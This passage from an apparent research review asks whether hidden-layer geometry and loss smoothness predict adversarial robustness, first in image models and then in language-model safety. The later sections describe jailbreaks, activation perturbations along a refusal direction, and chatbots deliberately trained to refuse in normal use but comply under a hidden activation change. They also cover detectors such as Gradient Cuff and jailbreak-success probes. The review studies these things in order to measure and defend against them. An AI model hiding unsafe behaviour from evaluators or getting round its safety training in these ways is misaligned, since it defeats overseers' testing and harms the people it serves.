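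The disagreement comes mostly from the baseline, because the attacks differ greatly in strength. Unlike FGSM, the attack that Ismalej and colleagues call $\ell_\infty$ divides the gradient by its largest entry, so only the most sensitive pixel moves by the full budget. At a nominal budget of 8/255, FGSM's perturbations were about four times as long as this attack's. The table shows the loss of accuracy at the largest budget, in percentage points.

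| Trained on | Lost under its own attack | Lost under FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 32.6 | 32.6 |
| $\ell_2$ attack | 39.8 | 41.2 |
| $\ell_\infty$ attack | 17.3 | 72.1 |
| Clean images only | – | 85.6 |

When every network is attacked with FGSM, accuracy and geometry rank the networks in the same order. Ismalej and colleagues also note that the two can agree when all the networks are tested on the same attacks. This agreement is a good reason to test networks on a common attack, but it doesn't show that geometry ranks robustness better than accuracy does.

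The sizes of the differences do vary between the two kinds of measure. Under FGSM at the largest budget, the normalised displacement was 0.414 for the undefended networks, 0.300 for those trained on the $\ell_\infty$ attack and 0.206 for those trained on FGSM. Training on the $\ell_\infty$ attack therefore gave 55% of the reduction in displacement that FGSM training gave, but only 25% of the reduction in lost accuracy. Displacement doesn't include the distance to the decision boundary or the direction of the movement, so it need not be proportional to lost accuracy.

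Compressing to three dimensions also affects the results. For the undefended networks under FGSM at 16/255, neighbour recovery was 87% in the original 64 dimensions but 25% after compression.

The study reports no correlation between geometry and robustness, and it uses only single-step attacks. These are a weak test for networks trained on FGSM, because such networks can withstand FGSM and still have zero robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The geometric measures also require an attacked copy of every image, so they save no time over measuring accuracy.

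Displacement and neighbour recovery could give a score for each image as well as for each network. Ismalej and colleagues averaged them over images and didn't test whether the images that moved furthest were the most vulnerable.

### How fast the eigenvalues decay

Another approach describes the shape of the whole set of hidden representations without using attacked copies of the images. Each image is a point in a layer's activation space, and principal component analysis finds the perpendicular directions along which these points vary most. The variances along these directions are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. In many networks, the $n$th largest eigenvalue is roughly proportional to $n^{-\alpha}$, so the tenth eigenvalue is about a tenth of the largest when $\alpha = 1$ and a hundredth when $\alpha = 2$.

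Jiang, Zhou and Huang (2020), in *Relationship between manifold smoothness and adversarial vulnerability in deep learning with local errors*, took the idea from recordings of mouse visual cortex, where $\alpha$ was slightly above 1. Theory from the mouse study shows that if the eigenvalues decay too slowly, the representations form a fractal, so tiny changes in the input can cause large changes in the activity. Faster decay allows a smooth representation. The eigenvalues don't depend on the loss, so they describe only the smoothness of the representation.

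They trained eight-layer networks on MNIST with an unusual method in which each layer learns from its own fixed random classifier. They estimated $\alpha$ from the ten largest eigenvalues at each layer. The estimate was below 1 at the first layer and rose with depth, and the deeper layers were also more robust.

As Gaussian noise grew stronger, accuracy and $\alpha$ fell together, and their relation was almost perfectly linear in the first three layers. As the FGSM attack grew stronger, $\alpha$ rose to a peak and then fell, so the same value of $\alpha$ could correspond to two different accuracies. $\alpha$ therefore tracks the effect of random noise on accuracy much better than the effect of an attack.

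Scale also complicates the comparison between layers. Jiang and colleagues added each perturbation to the activations entering a layer, not to the image. If activations are larger at deeper layers, a perturbation of fixed size is relatively smaller there, so those layers will look more robust regardless of their geometry.

In *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, Ren, Du and colleagues (2026) trained networks with three hidden layers either by ordinary backpropagation or one layer at a time. The layer-by-layer method kept the ratio of distances between classes to distances within classes close to a chosen target. On MNIST and greyscale CIFAR-10, the networks trained this way lost less accuracy under both FGSM attacks and Gaussian noise.

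The eigenvalues in this study followed two power laws, one for the largest eigenvalues and another for the rest. The smaller eigenvalues decayed more slowly in the ordinary networks, and Ren and colleagues attribute those networks' weaker robustness to this slower decay. But the exponent for the largest eigenvalues increased with depth in those networks, as it had in the 2020 study. An estimate from only the top ten eigenvalues could therefore miss the part of the spectrum that Ren and colleagues consider important.

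The comparison covers only two training methods, so many other differences could explain the result. The networks also used the tanh activation function, which can mask gradients just as sigmoid units can. Ruling out gradient masking would require a stronger attack than FGSM.

Eigenvalue decay might still be useful for comparing networks, but neither study tests it on a varied set of trained networks. It can't rank single inputs, because the eigenvalues come from a covariance matrix computed over many images.

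### Straight paths through the representation

In *Exploring Perceptual Straightness in Learned Visual Representations*, Harrington, DuTell and colleagues (2023) measured how sharply a network's representation turns as it processes successive frames of a video. Let $v_t = h(x_t) - h(x_{t-1})$ be the change in the representation $h$ from frame $x_{t-1}$ to frame $x_t$. The curvature is the angle between $v_t$ and $v_{t+1}$, averaged over the video. It is 0° if the representation moves in a straight line and 90° if it makes a right-angle turn at every frame. This curvature is unrelated to the Hessian of the loss.

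They tested existing networks on 12 short greyscale videos. Every adversarially trained image classifier had a straighter representation than its ordinary counterpart, and most were straighter than the pixels. Three of the best networks on a benchmark of blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted photographs didn't straighten the videos, and neither did most of the networks modified to tolerate small shifts of the image.

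Toosi and Issa (2023) found in *Brain-like Representational Straightening of Natural Movies in Robust Feedforward Neural Networks* that training on Gaussian noise does straighten the representation. So the contrast is not simply between robustness to attacks and robustness to corruption. The table shows some of their ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, with accuracy under a weak attack of $\ell_2$ size 0.1.

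| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Share kept | Straightens videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.4% | 52.3% | 69% | no |
| Gaussian noise, level 0.25 | 39.4% | 36.0% | 91% | yes |
| Gaussian noise, level 1 | 10.6% | 10.2% | 96% | yes |
| Adversarial, $\ell_2$ budget 3 | 58.5% | 57.8% | 99% | yes |

The networks that straighten videos keep a larger share of their accuracy under attack. But the ordinary network classifies more attacked images correctly than either noise-trained one, so ranking these networks by straightness would give the wrong order for robust accuracy.

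Harrington and colleagues related straightness directly to robust accuracy, using four CIFAR-10 networks trained with $\ell_2$ budgets of 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The straighter networks were more accurate under one of AutoAttack's versions of PGD. But the training budget affects both straightness and robustness, so the budget alone might predict robustness just as well.

They also found exceptions. Adversarially trained networks that label every pixel of an image had representations more curved than the input. A network whose first stage imitates the primary visual cortex resists attacks better than a standard one, but its later layers don't straighten the videos. They conclude that adversarial training, not robustness itself, produces the straightening.

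Niu, Savin and Simoncelli (2024), in *Learning predictable and robust neural representations by straightening image sequences*, trained networks to straighten sequences in which a picture gradually moves, changes size or changes colour. These networks were more robust to noise and attacks than networks of the same architecture trained to give every frame the same representation. This suggests that straightening can improve robustness, but Niu and colleagues compared training methods and didn't test whether curvature can rank networks by robustness.

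Multiplying all the activations by a constant leaves the angles unchanged, so curvature has the advantage that a layer's scale doesn't affect the comparison. But this also means that curvature doesn't measure how much the encoder stretches its inputs. An encoder that multiplies every input by 100 has the same curvature as one that leaves the input alone, although an attack moves its representation 100 times as far. The changes between video frames are also usually different from an attacker's perturbations. And measuring an angle requires at least three frames, so curvature can't be computed for a single photograph or used to identify which photographs are vulnerable.

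## Does smoothing the loss at hidden layers make a model harder to attack?

Training against perturbations at hidden layers has made several networks harder to attack, but no experiment isolates a smoother loss at those layers as the cause. The training usually changed other things too, and some studies never measured smoothness at a hidden layer. These experiments are still the closest to a causal test, because if hidden-layer smoothness itself matters, changing it should change robust accuracy. A correlation between the two could come from something else, such as how hard the images are to classify.

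### Fragile hidden layers in robust networks

Kumari and colleagues ran PGD on the activations at several layers of adversarially trained networks. The networks were less accurate under these attacks than under an attack on their input. Accuracy generally fell as the attacked layer got deeper, then recovered somewhat in the last few layers.

Part of this fragility may come from the attack budget. At each layer, they scaled it to the largest change that a real attack causes in any single activation, but the hidden attack could change every activation by that amount. Suppose a real attack changes one activation out of 100 by 1 and the rest by 0.1, which gives a displacement of length 1.4. A hidden attack with a budget of 1 can produce a displacement of length 10, which may be far beyond anything the attacker can reach through the input.

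They also used the hidden weak points to attack the input. Their Latent Attack finds a harmful displacement at a hidden layer, then searches for an input perturbation that reproduces it. On CIFAR-10 it left the network with 47.5% accuracy, compared with 47.4% under ten-step PGD. The two attacks were also nearly equal on CIFAR-100, so using the hidden weak points gave an attacker almost no advantage on the CIFAR networks. The Latent Attack was stronger on MNIST, where it reduced accuracy to 90.8%, compared with 92.5% under 100-step PGD.

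To remove the weak points, they fine-tuned each network for one to five epochs on a weighted sum of two losses, one on attacked inputs and one on attacked activations at a single layer. The table shows accuracy under 100 steps of PGD for this method and two controls: further ordinary adversarial training, and the same fine-tuning with random noise in place of the hidden attack.

| Dataset | Ordinary adversarial training | Hidden noise | Hidden attacks |
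|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.2% | 46.4% | 53.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.2% | 21.9% | 26.4% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 53.5% | 54.0% | 60.0% |
| Restricted ImageNet (nine classes) | 16.0% | 17.3% | 20.1% |
| MNIST | 92.9% | 92.2% | 93.3% |

The noise control shows that the hidden perturbations have to be adversarial. They also have to be well optimized: replacing PGD on the activations with a single FGSM step removed most of the gain on CIFAR-10. The table reports the best layer for each dataset, which could overstate the benefit, but choosing at random among four layers at each training step worked nearly as well on CIFAR-10.

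To check that the fine-tuning had changed the hidden layers, Kumari and colleagues repeated the attacks on those layers and found that most heads had become more robust. But the fine-tuning updated the whole network, and they didn't measure whether it also changed the encoder's stretch.

Another of their measurements suggests that smoother heads aren't necessary for robustness. They estimated local Lipschitz constants by adding random noise, and found that ordinary adversarial training lowered the whole network's constant but didn't consistently lower the heads' constants. Random noise can miss a single steep direction, though, so the heads may have become smoother in ways this test didn't detect.

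The attacks were fairly strong for 2019 and included two that estimate gradients from the network's outputs. AutoAttack, which often gives a lower robust accuracy than PGD, didn't exist yet, so a gain of four to seven points under PGD is uncertain.

### A penalty on the hidden gradient

Park and Lee wanted to make adversarial training faster. Perturbing hidden layers costs almost nothing extra, because backpropagation computes their gradients anyway. Their method, single-step latent adversarial training (SLAT), moves every activation at the chosen layers by a fixed step $\eta_k$ in the direction that raises the loss:

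$$\delta_k = \eta_k\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{h_k} L)$$

The network then trains on the loss with all these perturbations in place. To first order, that loss is

$$L + \sum_k \eta_k\,\|\nabla_{h_k} L\|_1$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. If the gradient at a layer is $(0.3, -0.2, 0.1)$ and the step is 0.03, the perturbation is $(0.03, -0.03, 0.03)$ and the loss rises by 0.018. SLAT therefore penalises the slope of the loss at each chosen layer.

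Park and Lee argue that a smaller gradient also means less curvature, because they approximate the Hessian by the gradient multiplied by its transpose. This approximation can be poor. For two classes and a ReLU head, the true curvature is $p_y/(1-p_y)$ times the approximate value, where $p_y$ is the probability of the correct class. This factor is 9 when $p_y$ is 0.9 and 99 when it is 0.99.

The results are for a WideResNet-28-10 trained on CIFAR-10 and attacked with a budget of 8/255. Every version of SLAT in the table also perturbs the input.

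| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 87.4% | 0.0% | 101 |
| SLAT, two early layers | 85.9% | 44.6% | 105 |
| SLAT, two later layers | 84.6% | 0.0% | – |
| SLAT, all four layers | 81.4% | 43.6% | – |
| FGSM with gradient alignment | 82.9% | 46.2% | 298 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 84.9% | 48.7% | 383 |

FGSM training often fails through catastrophic overfitting, in which the network suddenly loses its robustness to stronger attacks. SLAT prevented this by adding perturbations at two early hidden layers. Park and Lee also found that, after training, the gradients at both layers were smaller with SLAT than with the other methods. No other experiment in this group both measures hidden gradients directly and runs a full AutoAttack evaluation.

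This still doesn't show that reducing the gradient at the hidden layers made the model more robust. The gradient at the input also fell, which could explain the gain by itself. Gradient alignment, which makes the input gradients at nearby points agree and doesn't act directly on the hidden layers, gave slightly higher robust accuracy than SLAT. The measured gradient norms also depend on the scale of the activations. SLAT uses the same fixed step size at every layer, so training could weaken the perturbations by making the activations larger, as Goodfellow and colleagues had seen earlier.

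Smoothing the loss at the later layers failed. Park and Lee suggest that the loss mainly needs to be close to linear as a function of the early layers' activations, because the heads that start there contain all the deeper ones. A penalty at a late layer does not constrain most of the encoder, which can still amplify an attack.

### Choosing a layer by its intrinsic dimension

In language models, the best layer can be the last one. Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues proposed a rule for choosing the layer in *Exploiting the Layered Intrinsic Dimensionality of Deep Models for Practical Adversarial Training* (2024). Altinisik, Messaoud and colleagues published the method, called SMAAT (scalable manifold-aware adversarial training), at ICML in *Explaining the role of Intrinsic Dimensionality in Adversarial Training* (2025).

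The rule assumes that the representations of real data fill only a thin region of a layer's activation space, called the manifold. The intrinsic dimension $I$ is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point in it. Altinisik and colleagues estimate $I$ by dividing each point's distance to its second-nearest neighbour by its distance to the nearest. In theory the median of this ratio is $2^{1/I}$, which is 1.41 for two dimensions and 1.04 for twenty. They then divide the estimate of $I$ by the layer's width.

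If a layer's intrinsic dimension is low, most directions lead off the manifold, so a harmful perturbation will probably leave it. Earlier work had linked off-manifold training examples to robustness and on-manifold ones to clean accuracy. SMAAT therefore perturbs the layer with the lowest intrinsic dimension.

The layer SMAAT perturbs depends on the architecture. In BERT and RoBERTa, which are encoders that read a whole text at once, the normalised dimension fell with depth, so SMAAT perturbs the last layer. The dimension rose with depth in three vision models and in three decoders, which generate text one token at a time. For these models, SMAAT perturbs the first layer, which amounts to ordinary adversarial training.

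Two further tests fit this explanation. In BERT, robustness rose as Altinisik and colleagues moved the perturbation towards the last layer. In a vision transformer and the decoder Llama 2, adversarial training at the last layer alone left the models about as vulnerable as standard training did. However, any property that changes with depth in opposite directions in these models would explain the results equally well. Altinisik and colleagues measured the intrinsic dimension and how far attacked representations lie from the main directions of the data, but not the slope or curvature of the loss.

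Only the last layer of the text classifiers was trained, with all earlier layers frozen. The table gives average accuracy under three attacks that replace words.

| Model and dataset | Standard | SMAAT |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, news topics | 34.2% | 73.5% |
| BERT, film reviews | 8.7% | 67.4% |
| BERT, Yelp reviews | 8.0% | 75.9% |
| RoBERTa, news topics | 30.5% | 76.9% |
| RoBERTa, film reviews | 3.8% | 72.9% |
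| RoBERTa, Yelp reviews | 15.7% | 82.6% |

Clean accuracy changed by at most half a point. The encoder was frozen, so its stretch could not have changed and the gains must come from the head. This makes the cause of the gains easier to identify than if the whole network had been trained.

But the head may have become overconfident instead of robust. These attacks select words based on how the predicted probabilities change, and those probabilities barely change when the softmax is saturated. Training the last layer can easily enlarge the logits, and in the experiment by Raina, Tan and colleagues, larger logits were enough to make a model falsely appear robust. The 2024 paper reports no attack on recalibrated logits.

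AdvGLUE avoids this problem because it is a fixed collection of adversarial texts, which don't depend on the probabilities of the model under test. SMAAT raised average accuracy on AdvGLUE from 39.5% to 45.1% for BERT and from 27.5% to 39.6% for RoBERTa. These gains are much smaller, although the tasks and attacks also differ.

Overconfidence probably doesn't explain all of the improvement. Altinisik and colleagues also applied SMAAT to a retriever, which ranks passages by similarity and so has no class probabilities to saturate. An attacker added 50 passages designed to be retrieved for unrelated questions. SMAAT raised the share of questions whose top ten results contained none of these passages from 26.1% to 85.7%.

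### Sharp blocks in CLIP

In *The Geometry of Robustness*, Chopra, Halbe and colleagues (2026) choose layers by curvature instead. Their method, GRACE, fine-tunes CLIP, a model that matches images with text. For each transformer block, they estimated the trace of the loss Hessian with respect to the block's weights and divided it by the number of weights. In one 12-block version of CLIP, this curvature peaked in blocks 4 to 8, counting from 0. Because they measured curvature with respect to the weights, their results don't show how the loss curves when the activations change.

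GRACE trains the network to keep its loss low when an adversary changes both the image and the weights. It allows larger weight changes in the sharpest blocks. A second term in the training loss is meant to keep an image's features stable. It measures the volume spanned by three feature vectors, which come from the clean image, the attacked image and the network with altered weights. This volume is zero if all three vectors coincide, but also if only two do. The attacked features can therefore move a long way without increasing this term if the other two vectors match.

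Chopra and colleagues tested the models on ImageNet with one of AutoAttack's four attacks and a budget of 4/255.

| Fine-tuning method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.9% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA, adversarial | 52.5% | 24.4% |
| PMG-AFT, adversarial | 58.2% | 26.8% |
| GRACE | 74.2% | 25.4% |

GRACE's advantage over the other two adversarial methods is its clean accuracy. Its accuracy under attack is about the same as theirs.

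Concentrating on the sharpest blocks seemed to help, raising a combined robustness score from 17.2 to 22.2, although that score also counts ordinary accuracy on naturally difficult photographs. But TeCoA scored 22.5 when Chopra and colleagues restricted it to the same kind of low-rank weight updates that GRACE uses. So training on attacked images was enough to reach that score without targeting the sharp blocks.

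They also measured the sharpness of the whole network after four kinds of fine-tuning. The largest Hessian eigenvalue was about half as large for GRACE and TeCoA as for the two methods with no robustness. Only GRACE and TeCoA trained on attacked images, so the comparison can't separate the effect of flatness from that of adversarial training.

### Certifying that features stay similar

*Feature-Space Smoothing* (Xia, Ding and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on how far an attack can move the features. Its method builds on randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a majority vote. The new version scales the encoder's feature vector for each noisy copy to length 1, then averages these vectors.

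Let $c$ be the average cosine similarity between the noisy features and the clean ones, and let $S = (1+c)/2$. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, then for any perturbation of $\ell_2$ size at most $\epsilon$, the cosine similarity between the smoothed features of the attacked image and the original clean features is at least

$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(S) - \frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\right) - 1$$

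where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. With $c = 0.9$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, for example, the similarity stays above 0.5 for every perturbation up to a size of 0.49.

The guarantee covers the smoothness of the representation, not of the loss. To strengthen it, Xia and colleagues put a small denoising network in front of a frozen encoder and a correcting network behind it. For CLIP, this raised the average certified radius from 0.10 to 0.46. That is still tiny by the usual standards, since changing every colour value in a 224 by 224 pixel image by 8/255 gives a perturbation of length 12.2.

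Certifying features brought no clear gain for classification. With the same added networks, the average certified radius for CLIP's predicted label was 0.82 with this method and 0.83 with ordinary randomised smoothing. The advantage of certifying features is that the same guarantee can serve several tasks.

Xia and colleagues also attacked LLaVA, a language model that takes images as input. Under one attack with a budget of 16/255, smoothing raised LLaVA's classification accuracy from 3.8% to 87.2%. The attacker had full access to the encoder and the added networks. But the paper doesn't describe averaging the attack's gradients over the random noise, which had helped break the defence built on middle layers. A stronger attack might therefore succeed much more often.

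Their results also show that a classifier can still label images correctly after a large shift in their features. In one test, the attack pushed the protected CLIP features as far as possible from the clean ones. With an $\ell_2$ budget of 8, only 5.4% of images kept a similarity above 0.5, yet the classifier still labelled 86.6% correctly. This is weak evidence of robustness, because the attack wasn't trying to change the label.

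Under the 16/255 attack on LLaVA, an encoder adversarially trained with TeCoA had a slightly higher average similarity than the smoothed ordinary encoder (0.63 versus 0.60) but gave much lower accuracy (29% versus 87.2%).

### Why a useful intervention can be a poor predictor

Even if smoothing a hidden layer makes a network more robust on average, the smoothness at that layer may not predict which inputs are vulnerable. To do that, it would have to differ between vulnerable and robust inputs.

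Suppose three inputs have different logit margins, but each margin falls by 100 per unit of input change. An attacker can change each input by at most 8/255, or about 0.031. Training then halves the rate at which all three margins fall.

| Input | Logit margin | Input margin before | Input margin after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| B | 2 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| C | 4 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

A and B are vulnerable before training but only A is afterwards, so lowering the slope raised the share of robust inputs from one third to two thirds. But all three inputs have the same slope at each stage, so the slope can't rank them and has an AUROC of 0.5, while the logit margin ranks them perfectly.

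Successful smoothing could make the slope a worse predictor by making it more uniform across inputs. That would fit Ngnawé and colleagues' finding that the logit margin ranks inputs well in most adversarially trained networks. None of these training experiments reports how much the hidden slope varies between inputs, or whether it predicts which inputs an attack can flip.

A score for single inputs needs to include the gap between the winning class and its closest rival as well as the stability of the features. Xia and colleagues' certificate for labels combines the two. If two images have the same average similarity under noise, 0.9, and the same noise level, 0.5, feature stability alone would rate them as equally safe. But if the class vectors are perpendicular and the gaps in cosine similarity are 0.8 and 1.0, the certified radii are 0.14 and 0.30. Xia and colleagues used the formula to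 calculate certified accuracy and didn't test whether it ranks images by how easily a real attack changes their predicted labels.

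## Do hidden-layer measures predict failures of safety training in language models?

Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt written to make the model answer one anyway. There is no direct evidence yet that the smoothness of the loss at a hidden layer predicts which harmful requests an attacker can get a model to answer. The closest measure, the Latent Vulnerability Score, has been useful for comparing models but not for ranking prompts. Classifiers trained on hidden activations do predict which jailbreaks succeed, but they use learned features instead of smoothness, and they often fail on unfamiliar kinds of jailbreak.

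### What replaces the budget, the label and the loss

Most of the text models that SMAAT protected chose from fixed labels, such as "positive" or "negative" for a review. A chatbot writes free text, so the earlier definitions of an attack and a failure don't apply to it.

A language model's input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The first layer turns each token into a vector called an embedding. An attacker can add or swap tokens but can't shift an embedding slightly, because almost no point between two embeddings corresponds to a token. The gradient of the loss at the embeddings therefore mostly describes changes that no one can make by typing.

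There is also no agreed limit on how much a jailbreak may change a prompt. A jailbreak can rewrite a request completely or bury it in paragraphs of other text, so there is no standard input margin to predict. Perturbations of the hidden activations, however, can be measured by their length. Someone who can only send prompts may be unable to produce these perturbations, but anyone running an open-weight model can change its activations directly.

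Chen (2026) points out in *Computational Safety for Generative AI* that harmfulness depends on context and has no clear mathematical definition, so researchers use keyword rules or another AI model to judge whether an attack succeeded. Evasive answers are hard to label because they are neither refusals nor harmful answers. *The Missing Compliance Class* (2026) found that changing how answers were labeled moved the non-refusal rate by 16.3 percentage points, even with the same grader. Changing the set of harmful requests moved it by 15.3 points.

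Two losses can stand in for the cross-entropy of a classifier. The first measures how unlikely the model's original safe answer $y$ has become:

$$L(x, y) = -\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the answer, and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before it. If a refusal has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, the loss is 0.38. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Safety Robustness of LLMs in Latent Space*, used this loss to study how stable safe answers are when hidden activations change, and found that the same prompts tended to be fragile at many layers. The loss has a gradient at every layer, but the loss can rise without any failure, because the model may refuse in different words.

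The second loss is the probability that the model does not refuse:

$$\phi(x) = 1 - P(\text{refusal} \mid x)$$

This is closer to the behaviour of interest and doesn't depend on exact wording. However, it counts evasive or meaningless answers as failures. It is also hard to differentiate, because computing it involves sampling answers and checking each for a refusal.

### How the Latent Vulnerability Score works

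Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026), in *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, proposed the Latent Vulnerability Score (LVS) to measure how much safety a model loses per unit of hidden perturbation. They add a small perturbation $\delta$ to the activations at layer $\ell$, chosen to make a harmful answer more likely, and compare the model's answer $y$ without the perturbation to its answer $y'$ with it:

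$$\text{LVS}_\ell(x) = \frac{\max\left(S(y) - S(y'),\ 0\right)}{\log(1 + \|\delta\|_2) + 0.0001}$$

$S$ is a harmlessness score from a separate model, with higher values for safer text. A model's overall score at a layer is the median over prompts.

The LVS resembles a slope, since it divides a change in the output by the size of the change that caused it. But its numerator is a drop in the safety of the finished text rather than a rise in the loss. The score measures the response to a finite perturbation, so it can include curvature effects that a gradient would miss.

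The logarithm also makes the LVS less like a slope. If the harmlessness score falls by 1.5, the LVS is 31 for a perturbation of length 0.05, 0.65 for length 9, and 0.33 for length 90. The LVS behaves like a slope for short perturbations, but for long ones, making the perturbation ten times longer only roughly halves the LVS.

This makes the score sensitive to the scale of the activations. Jiang and colleagues set the perturbation limit as a fraction of the largest activation, so a layer with activations ten times larger gets perturbations ten times longer, and its LVS falls even if the harm is the same. At the embedding layer, two of their modified models had highest scores of 25.4 and 20.5, while a third stayed below 1. Jiang and colleagues attribute this spread to embedding scale and advise against comparing scores between model families. The length of $\delta$ is also computed over every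 token in the prompt, so a longer prompt tends to get a lower score for the same loss of safety.

A model that already gives harmful answers has an LVS near zero, because a perturbation can hardly make it less safe. If its harmlessness score falls only from −1.0 to −1.1 under a perturbation of length 9, its LVS is 0.04. A robustly safe model can have the same LVS, so the LVS is informative only alongside a measure of how safe the model's ordinary answers are.

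### What the score revealed

Jiang and colleagues built models with a hidden weakness to see whether ordinary safety tests can miss it. From each of three small chatbots (Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 3B), they made an openly harmful version and a "dissociated" version. They trained the dissociated version to refuse harmful requests in normal use but to comply after a particular small change to the activations at one middle layer.

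The table compares the original and dissociated versions. The last column gives the share of harmful requests each model answered under an optimised perturbation at that layer, no larger than the one used in training. The search for this perturbation did not use the direction from training.

| Model | Harmful answers, normal use | LVS | Harmful answers, perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, original | 0% | 0.22 | 3% |
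| Gemma, dissociated | 0% | 0.56 | 54% |
| Llama, original | 2% | 0.23 | 9% |
| Llama, dissociated | 0% | 0.71 | 86% |
| Qwen, original | 13% | 0.08 | 48% |
| Qwen, dissociated | 5% | 0.22 | 82% |

In normal use, the dissociated models looked at least as safe as the originals. A classifier applied to their unperturbed activations also classified both versions the same way. The LVS was 2.5 to 3.1 times higher for the dissociated versions, although for Qwen the prompt-by-prompt difference was too uncertain to rule out zero. Random perturbations of the same size produced harmful answers to at most 12% of requests, so the weakness lay in specific directions.

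The weakness was partly visible in the model's behaviour, though. The behavioural tests included only 15 simple jailbreak prompts. Five worked on the dissociated Llama and none on the original, but with so few prompts the difference wasn't statistically significant. A stronger automated attack that changed only the prompt succeeded on 52% of 25 requests to the dissociated Llama, compared with 16% for the original. More thorough behavioural testing might have revealed the weakness without access to the activations. The result also suggests that attackers can partly exploit the weakness through text, at least in this model.

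The comparison favours the LVS because the dissociated models were trained to fail under hidden perturbations, and the table gives the score at the layer where training introduced the weakness. An auditor examining an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. Jiang and colleagues describe the models as proof that such a gap can exist, not as evidence that it is common.

The LVS ranked the three original models in nearly the reverse of the correct order. Qwen had the lowest score and by far the highest rate of harmful answers under perturbation. The two columns use different perturbation limits and numbers of prompts, but the mismatch supports the advice not to compare scores between model families.

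Taking the median can also hide failures. At Qwen's last layer, a perturbation produced harmful answers to 25% of requests while the LVS was zero. The LVS is a median, so it is zero whenever more than half the prompts show no drop in safety, however badly the model fails on the others.

Jiang and colleagues surveyed five released models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and reported attack success rates but not the LVS. Optimised hidden perturbations did not work significantly better than random ones on any of the four safety-trained models. On one of them, Qwen2.5-7B, moving the activations along a fixed direction associated with refusal worked significantly better than moving them along a random direction. The model complied with 27% of requests, compared with 13% for the random direction.

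The LVS formula gives a value for each prompt, so it could in principle rank them. But none of the prompts used to compute it were used in the automated prompt attack, so the experiment can't show whether requests with a high LVS are easier to jailbreak. Computing the score is also itself a kind of attack, not a low-compute substitute for one, because it requires optimising a perturbation and generating a new answer for every prompt.

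### The slope of the refusal loss at the input

Hu, Chen and Ho (2024), in *Gradient Cuff*, measured smoothness more directly, but at the input rather than at a hidden layer. Their method detects jailbreak prompts using the refusal loss $\phi$. They plotted this loss around the embeddings of harmful and ordinary prompts and found it steeper around the harmful ones.

The method has two steps:

1. Sample ten answers to the prompt and reject it if more than half are refusals.
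2. Otherwise, estimate the gradient of the refusal loss at the embeddings and reject the prompt if the gradient's norm is above a threshold.

To estimate the gradient, the method shifts all the prompt's embeddings by the same small random vector and samples ten more answers. It does this for ten random vectors, for a total of up to 110 answers per prompt. The method sets the threshold using ordinary prompts, so that the two steps together reject no more than a chosen share of them.

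The table gives average results for six kinds of jailbreak on two chatbots from 2023. The percentages in brackets are the chosen limits on rejecting ordinary prompts.

| Model | Method | Ordinary prompts rejected | Jailbreak prompts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | First step only | 1.2% | 69.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | Both steps (1%) | 1.2% | 79.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | Both steps (5%) | 2.2% | 88.3% |
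| Vicuna 7B | First step only | 0.8% | 29.6% |
| Vicuna 7B | Both steps (1%) | 1.0% | 53.6% |
| Vicuna 7B | Both steps (5%) | 3.4% | 74.3% |

The second step clearly helps, especially on Vicuna, where it caught many more jailbreaks with almost no effect on ordinary prompts. But it may not be detecting a steep loss. Suppose a model refuses a prompt 30% of the time and shifting the embeddings makes no difference, so the true gradient is zero. Two refusal rates, each estimated from ten answers, would still typically differ by about 0.2 by chance. The method divides this difference by the step size of 0.02, giving an apparent slope of 10. A prompt that the model never refuses would have an apparent slope of zero.

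The estimated gradient can therefore be large simply because the model sometimes refuses a prompt and sometimes complies. Relative sharpness has the same weakness. A useful control would use all 110 answers to estimate the refusal rate and reject prompts whose rate exceeds a limit lower than one half. The main comparison in *Gradient Cuff* removes the second step without replacing it, so it doesn't separate the effect of the gradient from that of extra sampling.

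This is also a detection task, because the prompts already contain a jailbreak. The method doesn't predict which plain harmful requests an attacker could turn into successful jailbreaks.

GradSafe, another gradient-based detector, has given uneven results. It uses the gradients that a prompt produces in the model's weights, so it measures the weight landscape. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026), which proposes a rival detector, reports that GradSafe caught none of one kind of jailbreak on a Qwen model and 2.0% of another kind on a Mistral model. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) adapted GradSafe to conversations with several turns. The adapted version worked well when the harmless conversations were synthetic but much less well when they were real.

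Curvature is even less promising as a guide to safety. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) measured the loss's curvature at the hidden activations of language models. On two chatbots, changes along the sharpest directions affected refusal less than the other changes tested. Sharp curvature in a direction at a hidden layer therefore doesn't imply that changes in that direction will easily disrupt safety behaviour.

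### Probes that predict whether a jailbreak succeeds

In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts, covering 300 harmful requests and 35 methods, and ran them on five open-weight models. A separate AI model judged whether each answer fulfilled the harmful request. The researchers then trained small classifiers, or probes, to predict success from the attacked model's hidden activations at the prompt's last token, before that model had written anything.

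When the test attempts used the same methods as the training attempts, the probes were more than 80% accurate on three of the models and at least 70% accurate on the other two. Guessing would have been 50% accurate, because the data contained equal numbers of successes and failures. Accuracy rose slightly with depth, so it was not highest in the middle layers.

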